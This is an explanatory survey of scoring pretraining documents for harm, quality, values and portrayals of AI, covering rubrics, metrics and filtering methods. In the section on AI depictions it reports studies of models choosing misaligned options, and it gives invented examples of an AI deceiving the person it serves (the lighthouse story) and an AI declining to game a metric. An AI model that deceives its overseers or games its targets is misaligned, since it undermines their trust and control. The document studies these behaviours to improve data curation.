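# Scoring pretraining corpora for harm, values and other alignment-relevant attributes

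## What document scores are and what they are used for

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, called the pretraining corpus, and then on much smaller sets of instructions and conversations that turn it into an assistant. Most of a typical corpus comes from the public web, and developers add academic papers, code, books and encyclopedias. Each item in the corpus, such as a web page or a source file, is a document. Document scoring gives each document a number or label for an attribute, such as how harmful the text is, how useful it looks for training, what values it expresses or how it portrays AI. Developers use these scores to decide which text the model learns from and in what form.

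The usual raw material is Common Crawl, an archive of web pages collected by a non-profit of the same name. It holds over 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A single month's crawl came to 2.14 billion pages, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). Developers keep only a fraction of this. For the model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion crawled documents. Simple rules about web addresses, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The final training mix, with other sources added, had 3.87 billion documents and 5.93 trillion tokens. C4, a standard web corpus from 2020, had about 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, based on figures in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026).

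Nobody can read this much text. The web portion of the corpus in *K2-V2* (2025), another openly documented model, contains more than 3.5 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 117,000 years to read it.

So developers use a scorer, which here means anything that assigns the score: a word list, a small classifier, a reward model (a model trained on preferences to output one number for how good a text is) or a general language model with a prompt. The rubric is the written definition of the attribute and of each level on its scale. For example, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier to score about 500 million documents on a six-level scale from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and treated every document at or above a threshold of 3 as harmful. These documents contained 27.6 billion tokens,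 5.5% of the total.

### Four uses, and one web page

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a web page that shows why it matters how a document score is used. The page includes the caption of a picture postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes the bodies of the Black victims and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page consists of website boilerplate, such as image counts, a notice that there are no comments, and a prompt to register. Suppose a scorer gives this page a 3 for harm on the 0 to 5 scale.

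Filtering drops documents. With a threshold of 3 the page goes, and the fact about the souvenirs goes with it; with a threshold of 4 it stays. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, defined the operation exactly, in experiments that put one score to several uses on small models of 124 million parameters. Their scorer gave each sentence $x^i$ of a document $x$ a reward $R(x^i)$, which for toxicity was minus the probability that the sentence is toxic. A document contributed to training only if the average reward of its sentences exceeded a threshold $t$:

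$$\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|} R(x^i) > t$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of sentences. The harmless boilerplate on the Duluth page raises the mean, so the page could pass even if the scorer gave the caption a very low score.

Weighting keeps a document but changes how much it counts. One way to do this is to repeat good documents and thin out poor ones. An example curve in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of documents by quality and repeats the top 5% seven times. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a gentler approach that removes only clear noise, ranks the rest, and fills each quota from the top of the ranking. Another way is to scale the training signal itself. One method that Korbak and colleagues tested multiplies each sentence's contribution by $\exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$, where $R(x^i)$ is the sentence's reward and $\beta$ sets how steeply reward matters. For example, if $\beta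 = 0.5$ and a caption sentence has a toxicity probability of 0.5 (both numbers invented), its reward is $-0.5$ and its weight is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The model still learns from the caption, but at roughly a third of the strength of a harmless sentence.

Tagging leaves the text in the corpus and marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted copies of a special warning token at random positions in harmful passages, amounting to 5% of the sequence length. The model learned to associate the token with such text, and at generation time their search procedure discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the token. Korbak and colleagues put a good or bad marker before every sentence in the training data, then started the trained model's output with the good marker. The average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 under ordinary training to 0.0011. The same classifier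 labelled the training data and scored the output, so a human reader might have seen a smaller drop.

Rewriting replaces the text, and it can lose or add facts. Maini and colleagues had a language model turn the Duluth page into a conversation in which a child asks about the postcard and a parent explains what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. The opening they print is gentle and clear, but it leaves out Duluth, the year 1920 and the souvenir trade. It also puts the victims in trees, which the original caption does not mention.

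The same scores can lead to different results depending on which of the four uses is chosen. When Maini and colleagues trained a model only on documents with a score of 0, it complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on the raw data (both measured after further training on mathematics problems). Adding rewritten versions of documents with scores of 1 to 3 lowered the rate to 33.6%. Removing every document that scores above 0 is an extreme form of filtering, so the result should not count against filtering in general.

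Some recent work does not fit neatly into the four uses. Minder and colleagues used their harm scores to choose documents, then inserted a short first-person comment on the text into each one, leaving the original text unchanged. A language model wrote the comments in the voice of the assistant they wanted. This is closest to rewriting, though "annotating" would be a more accurate term.

### How to tell whether a scorer is any good

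Judging a scorer requires reference labels, which are labels for a sample of documents that are treated as correct. People or a stronger model can supply them. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that the team behind the Swiss model Apertus had volunteers label a representative sample, then tried several classifiers on it before running the chosen one over the full dataset. This was fine-tuning data, but the procedure is the same for a pretraining corpus. Maini and colleagues held out some of the labels that a GPT-4 model had produced and used those as reference labels, which takes less effort but passes on any mistakes GPT-4 makes.

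Here is an invented check on 10,000 documents.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer flags it | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| Scorer passes it | 100 | 9,300 | 9,400 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of documents that truly have the attribute, here 500 in 10,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly harmful: 400 of 600, or 67%. Recall is the share of harmful documents that the scorer flags: 400 of 500, or 80%. F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean,

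$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.67 \times 0.80}{0.67 + 0.80} \approx 0.73,$$

which stays low if either of them is low.

Plain accuracy would be 97%, and that figure is close to useless, because a scorer that never flagged anything would reach 95%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement $p_o$ between two labellers with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce if each kept its own flagging rate. In the table $p_o$ is 0.97 and $p_e$ is $0.05 \times 0.06 + 0.95 \times 0.94 = 0.896$, so

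$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.97 - 0.896}{1 - 0.896} \approx 0.71.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A scorer that never flags anything gets 0. The same formula works for two human annotators, and developers often use it to check whether a rubric is clear enough for people to apply consistently.

Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. Maini and colleagues wanted high recall, so they ran two scorers and took the higher score for each document. Precision also depends on the prevalence of harmful documents. The scorer in the table catches 80% of harmful documents and wrongly flags about 2% of harmless ones. With the same error rates on a corpus where only 0.5% of documents are harmful, its precision would fall to about 16%, meaning about five of every six flagged documents would be harmless.

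### Quality, harm and values

A quality score estimates whether a text is useful for training. In practice, it often measures similarity to text that somebody has already judged good. The Olmo 3 quality classifier, for example, used several instruction and chat datasets and a collection of plain-language explanations as positive examples, and ordinary web pages as negative examples. A harm score estimates how dangerous, abusive or otherwise objectionable the content is. A value score estimates how closely the attitudes in a text match a stated set of values or, more narrowly, how the text portrays a particular subject.

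These scores can vary independently. A clear guide to making a poison should score high on both quality and harm, while a page of garbled product listings scores low on both. The Duluth page probably scores low on quality, since most of it is boilerplate, and middling on harm. It is hard to score on values because the caption reports an atrocity without approving or condemning it. An essay arguing that an AI system ought to deceive its operators might be very well written and contain no slur, threat or dangerous recipe, in which case only a value score would flag it.

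In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used a blocklist to find general discussion of AI and negative mentions of other intelligent non-human entities. It flagged 9.30% of their pretraining data. A harm classifier would presumably have given most of these documents low scores. Training without them lowered the rate at which models chose the misaligned option in written scenarios from 45% to 31%. Keeping them and adding synthetic stories about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

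There is direct evidence that quality scores cannot replace harm scores. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) built a common kind of quality filter, which keeps web text that resembles Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences, but over 90% of those that word lists or toxicity classifiers had flagged as harmful. Quality classifiers also respond to style. In a result cited in *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026), rephrasing documents in the style of Wikipedia reversed a widely used educational-quality classifier's decision for about 7% of them.

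Some developers therefore score the attributes separately. *JT-Safe* (2025) uses one model for text quality, another for the audience a document suits, and a third for safety. The safety model detects pornography and illegal content, as well as politics and advertising, which many other developers would not count as harms.

### From word lists to rubrics

Developers of early language models did not score their training data for harm. Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a corpus of books, and controlled the content only by choosing those sources. When developers turned to the open web, they began by filtering it with word lists and URL blocklists. C4 was filtered with a public list of obscene words, and RefinedWeb, a large web corpus from 2023, with a blacklist of sites. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) lists filters including Google's SafeSearch, used for the model Chinchilla,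 and a pornography filter used for BLOOM. Such methods are crude but take almost no compute, and the first step of the Olmo 3 web pipeline is still a URL blocklist for spam and adult sites.

Toxicity classifiers came next, and developers mostly took them from comment moderation. Dolma's developers used a classifier trained on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, and the developers of Gopher and Gemini used Perspective API, a commercial service for spotting toxic comments. These classifiers are a poor fit for web pages. Korbak and colleagues had to split their documents into sentences because their classifier was trained on short texts. They also inherited its definition of toxicity, a rude or disrespectful comment "somewhat likely to make you leave a discussion". The Duluth caption is not rude to anyone, so a classifier that follows this definition is unlikely to flag it.

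In the most recent approach, developers write a rubric for documents, have a strong language model apply it to a sample, and train a small classifier on the resulting labels, a step called distillation. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-embedding model on about 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4. A year later, Minder and colleagues used a classifier from that project on their 500 million documents. If the dataset is small enough, developers can skip distillation. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen 3 8B scores every document in a training set from 0 to 5 against a written safety rubric.

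### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models, most of which they found through six public leaderboards. (Their counts are inconsistent, since they list 47 reports in a first round and 13 in a second, which makes 60.) They sorted the strategies described in the reports into eight categories: relying on authoritative sources, seeding from selected links, quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word rules, URL blacklists, human involvement, and an unspecified "safety policy". Google's Gemini is an example of the last category, since its developers wrote only that they filter harmful content "based on our policies".

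Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of harm filtering for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-2. That count slightly overstates the gap in reporting, because two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are fine-tuned versions of other developers' models and never had their own pretraining corpus. Developers may also have filtered for harm without reporting it. Most of the reports on the other models name a method but don't include the scripts needed to repeat it.

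According to Stranisci and Hardmeier, criticism of large language models in 2021 prompted a period of fairly open reporting on filtering, but later reports went back to generic sentences. The dates do not fit perfectly, because C4, one of their examples of openness, appeared in 2020. Recent reports are indeed vague, however, and have remained so since the survey. The safety section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions automated filtering to "detect, remove, or redact content", including sexual material and personal data, but names no scorer, threshold or share of documents removed. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, give the classifier, the scale, the threshold and the number of tokens above it, and have released their code and data.

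## Writing the rubric

A harm threshold such as the 3 that Minder and colleagues used catches different text depending on how the rubric defines a 3. In an example from *PReMISE* (2026), a paper on rubrics for grading chatbot answers, a grading model told to look for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may give a high score to a fluent one that promises a 60-day return window, even though the shop's policy allows only 30 days for electronics. The paper's remedy is to edit the rubric and leave the model unchanged, since the same model measures something different under different instructions.

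### Four choices

The first step is to choose the attribute to score. "Harm" can mean that a text would upset a reader, that a reader could use it to hurt someone, or that a model trained on it would behave worse. A graphic account of a road accident upsets people but teaches them nothing dangerous, while a dry list of reagents might teach something dangerous without upsetting anyone. A developer who filters a pretraining corpus cares mostly about the trained model, but that effect isn't visible in the text, so rubric writers tend to describe the effect on a human reader. For instance, the scoring prompt of Maini and colleagues defines safety much as a film rating would, as "appropriateness for public use, educational environments, or general audiences".

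The writer then chooses a scale. Yes or no is the simplest, and it suits an attribute like personal information. In *propella-1* (Idahl, Droste and colleagues, 2026), a set of small models that label documents for 18 properties, the annotator decides only whether a text could identify a private individual. Ordered levels carry more information, but using them means claiming that everything at level 3 is worse than everything at level 2. Separate categories don't rank documents, and a document can belong to several at once. For example, *propella-1* gives an article on trade between the EU and China both the European and the East Asian label.

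Annotators can also compare two texts instead of rating one. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026), a language model reads two samples and a list of rules, then picks the sample that follows each rule better, or "None" if the rule cannot apply to either. With this method, the rubric's writer doesn't have to define levels. But comparisons only produce a ranking, and a developer who wants to drop harmful documents also needs a cutoff for what counts as harmful.

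Most pages contain more than one piece of evidence, so the rubric needs a rule for combining them. Suppose a page has a mild swear word (level 1), a stock tip without a disclaimer (level 2) and a passing reference to an election (level 2). The page gets a 2 if the rubric uses the highest applicable level, but a 5, the same as a call to violence, if it adds the points. Adding makes more sense when each point measures part of a single quality, as when a tutorial gets one point for an explanation, one for an example and one for exercises. Maini and colleagues chose the highest applicable level and included the instruction "do not sum points". However, their prompt begins by describing points assigned across categories and a "total score", which an annotator could easily take to mean a sum.

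The last choice is whether to score sentences, chunks or whole documents, and it interacts with the combining rule. Suppose that one sentence in a thousand contains something at level 4, independently of its neighbours. Under the highest-level rule, a page of 20 sentences then has about a 2% chance of scoring 4, and a book of 2,000 sentences has an 86% chance. Long documents will look more harmful than short ones simply because they are long. Scoring chunks and storing each chunk's score avoids this, but each chunk is then judged without the rest of the text. A mismatch of units can also cause problems later. Minder and colleagues selected documents by a score for the whole text, but the model that wrote their first-person comments saw only the part before a randomly chosen insertion point. A document that scored 4 because of its last paragraph may therefore carry a comment about its harmless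 opening.

### The 0 to 5 safety rubric

The rubric of Maini and colleagues is worth reading closely because other developers have reused the classifier trained on it. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Score | What earns it | A page that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 0, safe | No profanity, adult themes, violence or references to illegal activities | A bread recipe |
| 1, minimally unsafe | Mild profanity or slang; non-explicit references to alcohol; mild romance; casual mentions of stressful topics | A restaurant review that praises the wine |
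| 2, slightly unsafe | Minor insults or sarcasm; mild financial, legal or medical advice without professional endorsement or disclaimers; brief, indirect mentions of politics, religion or controversy | A travel blog that mentions a local election |
| 3, moderately unsafe | Stereotypes or prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent; adult themes and non-graphic sexual content; moderate violence; brief mentions of weapons, self-harm or crime | A village history that mentions a poacher's trial |
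| 4, clearly unsafe | Strong profanity or slurs; detailed advice that could lead to harm; extremist beliefs or conspiracy theories; detailed references to illegal activities; encouragement of self-harm or violence | A long court report on a burglary |
| 5, highly unsafe | Hate speech, threats or calls to action against people; graphic adult content involving illegal activities; instructions for illegal or harmful acts; personal information disclosed without consent | A leaked staff phone list |

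The levels are named as if they measured a single quantity that increases from top to bottom, but the criteria change subject along the way. Level 1 is about what suits small children. Level 2 adds professional liability, such as unlicensed advice, and sensitive topics, such as politics and religion. The prompt describes such text as possibly "off-topic for certain audiences", which has nothing to do with safety. At level 3 a brief mention of self-harm is enough, so a page that gives the number of a suicide helpline would get the same score as a page of ethnic stereotypes. Level 5 includes both privacy breaches and hate speech, although a developer might want to redact the phone numbers from a page and keep the rest, which no one would consider doing with hate speech.

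The levels also leave gaps. Level 2 covers only brief and indirect mentions of religious belief. An ordinary sermon is neither brief nor indirect, and it is not extremist, so no level describes it and the annotator has to guess.

This affects how to interpret results that use the scale. Maini and colleagues trained a model only on documents with a score of 0. If the rubric is applied literally, this removes every page that mentions wine, an election or a crime, which is far more than the harmful text. The threshold of 3 that Minder and colleagues used includes the poacher's trial. They lost little because they kept the text and added a comment, but a developer who drops everything scored 3 or above would lose a lot of local history.

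The prompt contains one worked example, a statement that "we should overthrow the government because they are all corrupt", which gets a 4 for extremist beliefs and illegal activity. The statement mentions no country, method or target, and the American Declaration of Independence makes much the same case. The 4 is also hard to derive from the level definitions. Someone could read the statement as a political opinion, which would put it near level 2, or as one of the "calls to action against individuals or groups" at level 5, and the score is supposed to be the highest applicable level. An example should clarify a boundary that the definitions leave open, but this one adds ambiguity, and there is no example for the boundary between 2 and 3, where Minder and colleagues later put their threshold.

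The prompt requires the annotator to give a short reason with each score, which is worth copying. Maini and colleagues report that this improved the scoring, and it also makes mistakes easy to spot. When one of the models they tried gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for preschoolers, the stated reason was "illegal activity". However, the output format puts the score before the reason, so a model that writes only the required output generates the score before any explanation. It would be better to ask for the reason first.

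Asking separately what a text is about, how much usable detail it gives, and whether its author approves of the subject would remove most of the mixing between these attributes. Some developers have started doing this. For example, one scheme uses the labels Safe, Topical and Toxic, which separates text that only discusses a harmful subject from text that is itself harmful.

### Values and ethics

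It is harder to write a rubric for values, because text seldom states them explicitly. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) describes moral and value signals in text as "indirect, sparse, and diffuse". The obvious starting points for a rubric are a written constitution and a psychological theory of values.

A constitution is a document in which a developer sets out how its model should behave, such as the one Anthropic publishes for Claude. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a rubric drawn partly from it. Each item has its own scale, and the grader must score every response on every item. Level 0 typically means either that the behaviour was absent or that the conversation gave no occasion for it. This works for the chatbot answers the paper grades, but it would work badly on web text. On an item about admitting one's mistakes,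 a page of football results would score 0, and so would the memoir of a surgeon who covered up a fatal error, although only the surgeon had a mistake to admit. A rubric for web text would need a separate "does not apply" option. Its writer would also have to decide whose conduct counts, since a constitution is about an assistant, while a web page has an author, the people it describes and sometimes the people it quotes.

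Even for chatbot answers, *Reflect* (2026) calls judging whether a text conforms to a principle "inherently complex and subjective", although GPT-4.1's ratings were reasonably consistent with those of 50 human participants. Minder and colleagues avoided the problem by using their constitution only for the inserted comments. They added an equally large random sample of harmless documents to the harmful ones, so that the assistant's voice would not appear only next to harmful text.

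The most common theory is psychologist Shalom Schwartz's, which treats values as broad goals that motivate people everywhere. *MoVa* (2025) lists his ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. A later version of the theory splits them into 19. The list is descriptive and includes power as well as benevolence, so an annotator who applies it records which motives a text appeals to, and the developer still has to decide which of them a model should learn from.

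*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026), a corpus of 2,648 news articles and party manifestos in nine languages, shows how hard labelling values in text is, even for specialists. The 66 annotators all had research experience with human values. They trained on flashcards of increasing difficulty and met regularly to discuss problem cases. For each text they had to mark a passage that expressed a value, usually a sentence or less, pick one of 19 values, and record whether the text presented it as attained or as constrained, meaning blocked or under threat. Security was the most frequent of the ten basic values or close to it in every language, and it appeared more often as constrained than as attained. Without the attained or constrained label, a rubric would give a speech about a safe city and a speech about a crime wave the same entry.

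The annotators' agreement, measured before senior experts settled the disputes, was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, was 0.486 for the 19 values and 0.546 after merging them into ten, both below a commonly cited minimum of 0.667. One disputed passage said that a change to licensing tests would provide more qualified drivers to take children to school. One annotator labelled it as concern for the welfare of others, and another as the security of society. Annotators were supposed to prefer the value that the text expressed most directly, but neither label is wrong and that rule doesn't settle which one to use here.

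Two features of the method probably inflate the alpha. The method compares only passages that both annotators marked with at least half their words in common, so it seems to leave out cases where one annotator saw a value and the other saw none. The project team also picked articles likely to contain values, because earlier work suggested that only about a third of texts do. In an unselected web corpus, annotators would have to decide far more often whether a text contains a value at all.

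People may also miss values that are present in a text. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) reports that language models found more moral content in social media posts than human annotators did, and that an independent expert judged the models correct in most of the cases checked. But those cases came from posts where the models had found substantially more than the annotators. Selecting cases this way helps to find human oversights, but it is a poor way to estimate how often the models report moral content that isn't there.

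Rubrics for scoring ordinary web pages for moral content or prosocial behaviour seem to be rare, although some developers may have unpublished ones. The closest is a scale for short descriptions of acts in *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026). It runs from −2 for extreme harm (poisoning a neighbour's dog), through −1 (punching a friend in an argument), 0 for everyday behaviour (drinking orange juice in the gym) and +1 (returning a lost wallet with the cash still in it), to +2 for exceptional virtue (running into a burning building to save a stranger). The prompt includes an instruction to treat the levels as absolute and not to rank the acts in a batch against each other. This matters for a corpus because a document's score should not depend on which others are scored with it. At least one of three human annotators marked 33 of the 229 acts as ambiguous in intensity, even though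 each was a single act described in plain words.

A web page may describe dozens of acts. If an arsonist sets a house on fire and a passer-by rescues the child inside, adding −2 and +2 gives 0, the same score as a story in which nothing good or bad happens. Anyone who adapts a scale for single acts to whole documents should score the worst and best conduct separately.

### How AI behaves in a text

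Tice and colleagues filtered the training data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model with a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories, rather than scoring documents for how AI behaves in them. Some terms are enough on their own to exclude a document. These are AI companies, AI safety organisations, fictional villains such as Skynet, and general vocabulary such as "large language models". Other terms count only in pairs. The filter removes a document if it contains a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous", anywhere else in the text.

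Tice and colleagues put recall ahead of precision. They labelled 529 documents, of which 230 showed AI or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the data. It flagged just under 10% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, the smaller, higher-quality material used at the end. Because they built the list using the labelled documents, its recall on new text is unknown.

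The filter is imprecise, as some of the removed documents printed in the paper show. One is a report on a public hearing about military ethics, and another is an article that credits AI with diagnosing cancer before warning of misuse. A third is a podcast transcript, and most of the printed text advertises a free networking course. Its only alarming line, about "genocidal conflict", concerns a hypothetical human-like species. The negative nouns include "goals", so the filter would presumably also remove a page on which a school robotics club lists its goals.

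Filtering also reduced the rate of misaligned choices on a second set of questions, drawn from a textbook, from 40% to 22%. But the filter removed nearly all talk of AI, friendly or hostile, along with some pages about other things, so this result can't show how much of the drop came from removing stories in which an AI behaves badly.

Adding stories about well-behaved AI had the bigger effect, though they made up only about 1% of all training tokens. Tice and colleagues had generated the stories around the first set of questions, so some of the drop to 9% might reflect familiarity. But the rate also fell on the textbook questions, for which they wrote no documents, from 40% to 6%. Adding stories of misbehaving AI raised the rate on the first set from 45% to 51% and left the rate on the textbook questions at 40%. Each result comes from a single training run. Still, adding good examples seems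 to have had more effect than removing bad ones, and a developer who wants to use this has to be able to find good examples in existing text.

A keyword list cannot record what the AI does. "The robot deceives its owner" and "the robot never deceives its owner" both contain "robot" and "deceives". A keyword list would be especially likely to misjudge the documents that worked best, since in many of them the AI considers a harmful action before deciding against it.

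The table below is a small, untested rubric for AI depictions, meant as an illustration. It comes with three rules. An AI is any machine or program that chooses its own actions. The annotator reads the whole document and goes by what the AI finally does, not by what it considers. If the AI deceives the people it answers to, that counts as treating them badly, whatever the motive.

The three documents are also invented:

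- A clinic's report describes a scheduling AI that could have met its waiting-time target by deleting appointments. It told the staff about the loophole instead. The report adds that an AI that manipulates its records would have looked better on paper.
- The manual for a robot vacuum cleaner warns that stairs are dangerous.
- In a short story, a mind called the Steward runs a lighthouse. It tells the keeper that a storm is still raging, because it is afraid she will drown if she leaves.

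| Question | Permitted answers | Clinic report | Vacuum manual | Lighthouse story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What part does an AI play? | none, mentioned, acts | acts | mentioned | acts |
| How does it treat the people it answers to? | well, badly, mixed, not shown | well | not shown | badly |
| Does it turn down a harmful option? | yes, no, not shown | yes | not shown | no |
| Is the text fact or fiction? | fact, fiction, unclear | fact | fact | fiction |

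Tice and colleagues' list would remove the clinic report ("AI" and "manipulates") and the vacuum manual ("robot" and "dangerous"). It would probably keep the lighthouse story, which may never use a word for a machine. If the aim were to remove bad behaviour and keep good behaviour, the list would get all three wrong.

The lighthouse story is a deliberately awkward case. Without the rule on deception, one annotator would call the Steward caring, another would call it a liar, and many similar stories would end up labeled "mixed". Other cases remain open, such as an AI that refuses an unlawful order from its owner. A developer could settle them in different ways, but needs to write the decisions down and then have two people label a few hundred pages to see whether they agree. A developer could also reasonably run a broad keyword list first and apply the rubric only to the documents it matches.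 This would leave about a tenth of the documents to score, but would miss the lighthouse story.

### One overall score or several properties

If the four questions were combined into a single score, say from −2 for a hostile AI to +2 for a trustworthy one, the vacuum manual would get a 0, and so would a story in which an AI does one good and one terrible thing. Idahl and colleagues object to single scores more generally. Many developers select text by a single score for educational value. A legal analysis full of careful reasoning can get a low score because it wasn't written to teach, and a well-made tutorial can get a high one even if it contains heavy advertising, outdated facts or somebody's home address.

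*propella-1* instead uses 18 properties in six groups: the state of the text, its type and subject, its quality, its audience and purpose, safety, and geography. Eleven properties have ordered levels, five allow several labels at once, one is a yes or no, and one is a one-sentence summary. A developer can then select documents with analytical reasoning, little commercial bias and no personal information, and can change those criteria later without scoring the corpus again. The Duluth postcard page from the previous section is about a 3 on the scale of Maini and colleagues. Under *propella-1*, it would plausibly be labeled as mostly boilerplate, free of advertising, relevant to the United States and of some concern for safety. Those labels are enough to suggest trimming the page rather than dropping it.

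Idahl and colleagues' process for writing their rubric is a useful model. They began with a long list of candidate properties, merged those that overlapped, and threw out any that did not lead to a distinct filtering decision. Pilot rounds then showed where definitions were unclear. The work took about two weeks and produced roughly 8,000 words, with positive and negative examples, borderline cases and short decision trees. To rate educational value, for instance, the annotator first looks for explicit learning goals or a syllabus ("high"), then for step-by-step instructions with examples or exercises ("moderate"), and so on down to "none".

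Detailed instructions seem to help. When Idahl and colleagues gave general-purpose models a short version of the instructions, agreement with the reference labels was consistently worse than with the full text. Those labels came from another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which probably also worked from the full text. If so, some of the gain only shows that two models agree more when given the same instructions.

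A detailed criterion can also fail to measure what it is meant to. Under the rubric, a text with at least five words such as "because", "therefore" or "suppose" per thousand tokens reaches the "explanatory" level for reasoning or higher, a threshold that many bad arguments would meet.

Even separate scores can mix different kinds of content. The safety property of *propella-1* is a single scale with five levels: safe, mild concerns, not safe for work, harmful and illegal. A graphic medical description falls under "not safe for work", one step below a guide to self-harm, though the two differ in kind. The top level depends on the law, which varies by country. None of the 18 properties covers values or the portrayal of AI, so a developer who wants to score those would have to add them.

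Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each of the five quality tiers of Nemotron-CC, a large web corpus, to see what a single score hides. The top tier was better on average, but it still contained pure marketing, thin content and incomplete pages. They have not yet tested whether choosing training text by several properties produces a better model than choosing it by a single score. Until someone does, the case for scoring properties separately is mostly practical, since a developer can combine separate scores into one later but cannot recover them from a single score.

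## Telling depiction and discussion of harm from endorsement

A word list or toxicity classifier responds mostly to the words on the page, so it could flag text that depicts or discusses harm even when the writer is not in favour of it. For example, a local newspaper might report that a councillor shouted a racial slur at a shopkeeper, and print the word. A charity's page on suicide prevention might tell families which medicines to lock away. The narrator of a novel might beat his dog and explain at length why the dog deserves it. Someone might answer a post about greedy immigrants by repeating its main claim and showing that it is false. A museum label might describe a postcard of a lynching.

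People can usually tell whether a text endorses harm or only depicts or discusses it, but the clues vary. A newspaper puts a councillor's slur in quotation marks and attributes it to the councillor. A charity gives a helpline number. A novel whose narrator approves of cruelty throughout is harder to judge, because the author's own view may only become clear in the ending. If the novel opens with the narrator defending the beating of dogs, a scorer given only those pages has no evidence that the author disagrees.

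### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) applies the distinction to counterspeech, which is online writing that opposes someone else's hateful or false claims. Counterspeech usually has to mention the claim, often in its original wording. For example, one post in the paper's data says that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats those words, traces them to medieval stereotypes and rejects them.

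When asked whether each text used the problematic language or only mentioned it, GPT-4, then one of the best models available, mistook 20% of the replies to hate speech for uses. When asked instead whether a text was hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, and Perspective API's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20%. GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies more often when it had also mistaken them for uses. On replies to hate speech and misinformation combined, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of those it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of the rest.

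Quotation marks were associated with more errors. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. The first figure seems to rest on only about 20 replies, since the corresponding percentages for all three models tested are multiples of 5. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people quote more severe language verbatim because quotation marks distance them from it. If so, newspapers and court reports are at particular risk of being wrongly flagged. Errors were rarer when the writer used strong words such as "lies" or "fake news", so a calm encyclopedia entry might be wrongly flagged more often than an angry rebuttal.

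A better prompt cut GPT-4's false positives for hate speech on the replies from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. The prompt defined the distinction, stated that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and had GPT-4 reason step by step before answering. The added instruction alone lowered false positives to 5.4%, so the examples and the reasoning account for about half of the reduction.

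The distinction does not cover all five cases above. It applies to words and phrases, and a long page may use some hateful phrases and mention others. The suicide-prevention page may contain no hateful phrases. The novel's narrator means what he says, even though the novelist does not endorse it. To score a whole document, a rubric has to include the author's stance, meaning the author's attitude to the harm the text depicts.

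### Safe, Topical and Toxic

*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) uses this distinction to label web pages for each of five harms. A page is Safe if it has nothing to do with the harm, Topical if it discusses the harm neutrally or critically, and Toxic if it promotes the harm or explains how to do it. The same page can be Toxic for one harm and Topical for another.

They then wrote a prompt for GPT-4o to apply the scheme, and trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on GPT-4o's labels. The table gives examples of the categories and both scorers' F1 for identifying Toxic pages.

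| Harm | Topical | Toxic | Prompt, judged by experts' labels | HarmFormer, judged by the prompt's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | A history of riots and protests | A harassment campaign | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Ideological harm | An article on why some people believe the Earth is flat | Health disinformation | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Sexual content | A page on how pornography affects relationships | A pornography site | 0.88 | 0.91 |
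| Illegal activities | An introduction to ethical hacking | A guide to buying drugs on the dark web | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Self-inflicted harm | Clinical guidelines for eating disorders | Instructions for vomiting quickly and quietly | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Any of the five | | | 0.83 | 0.85 |

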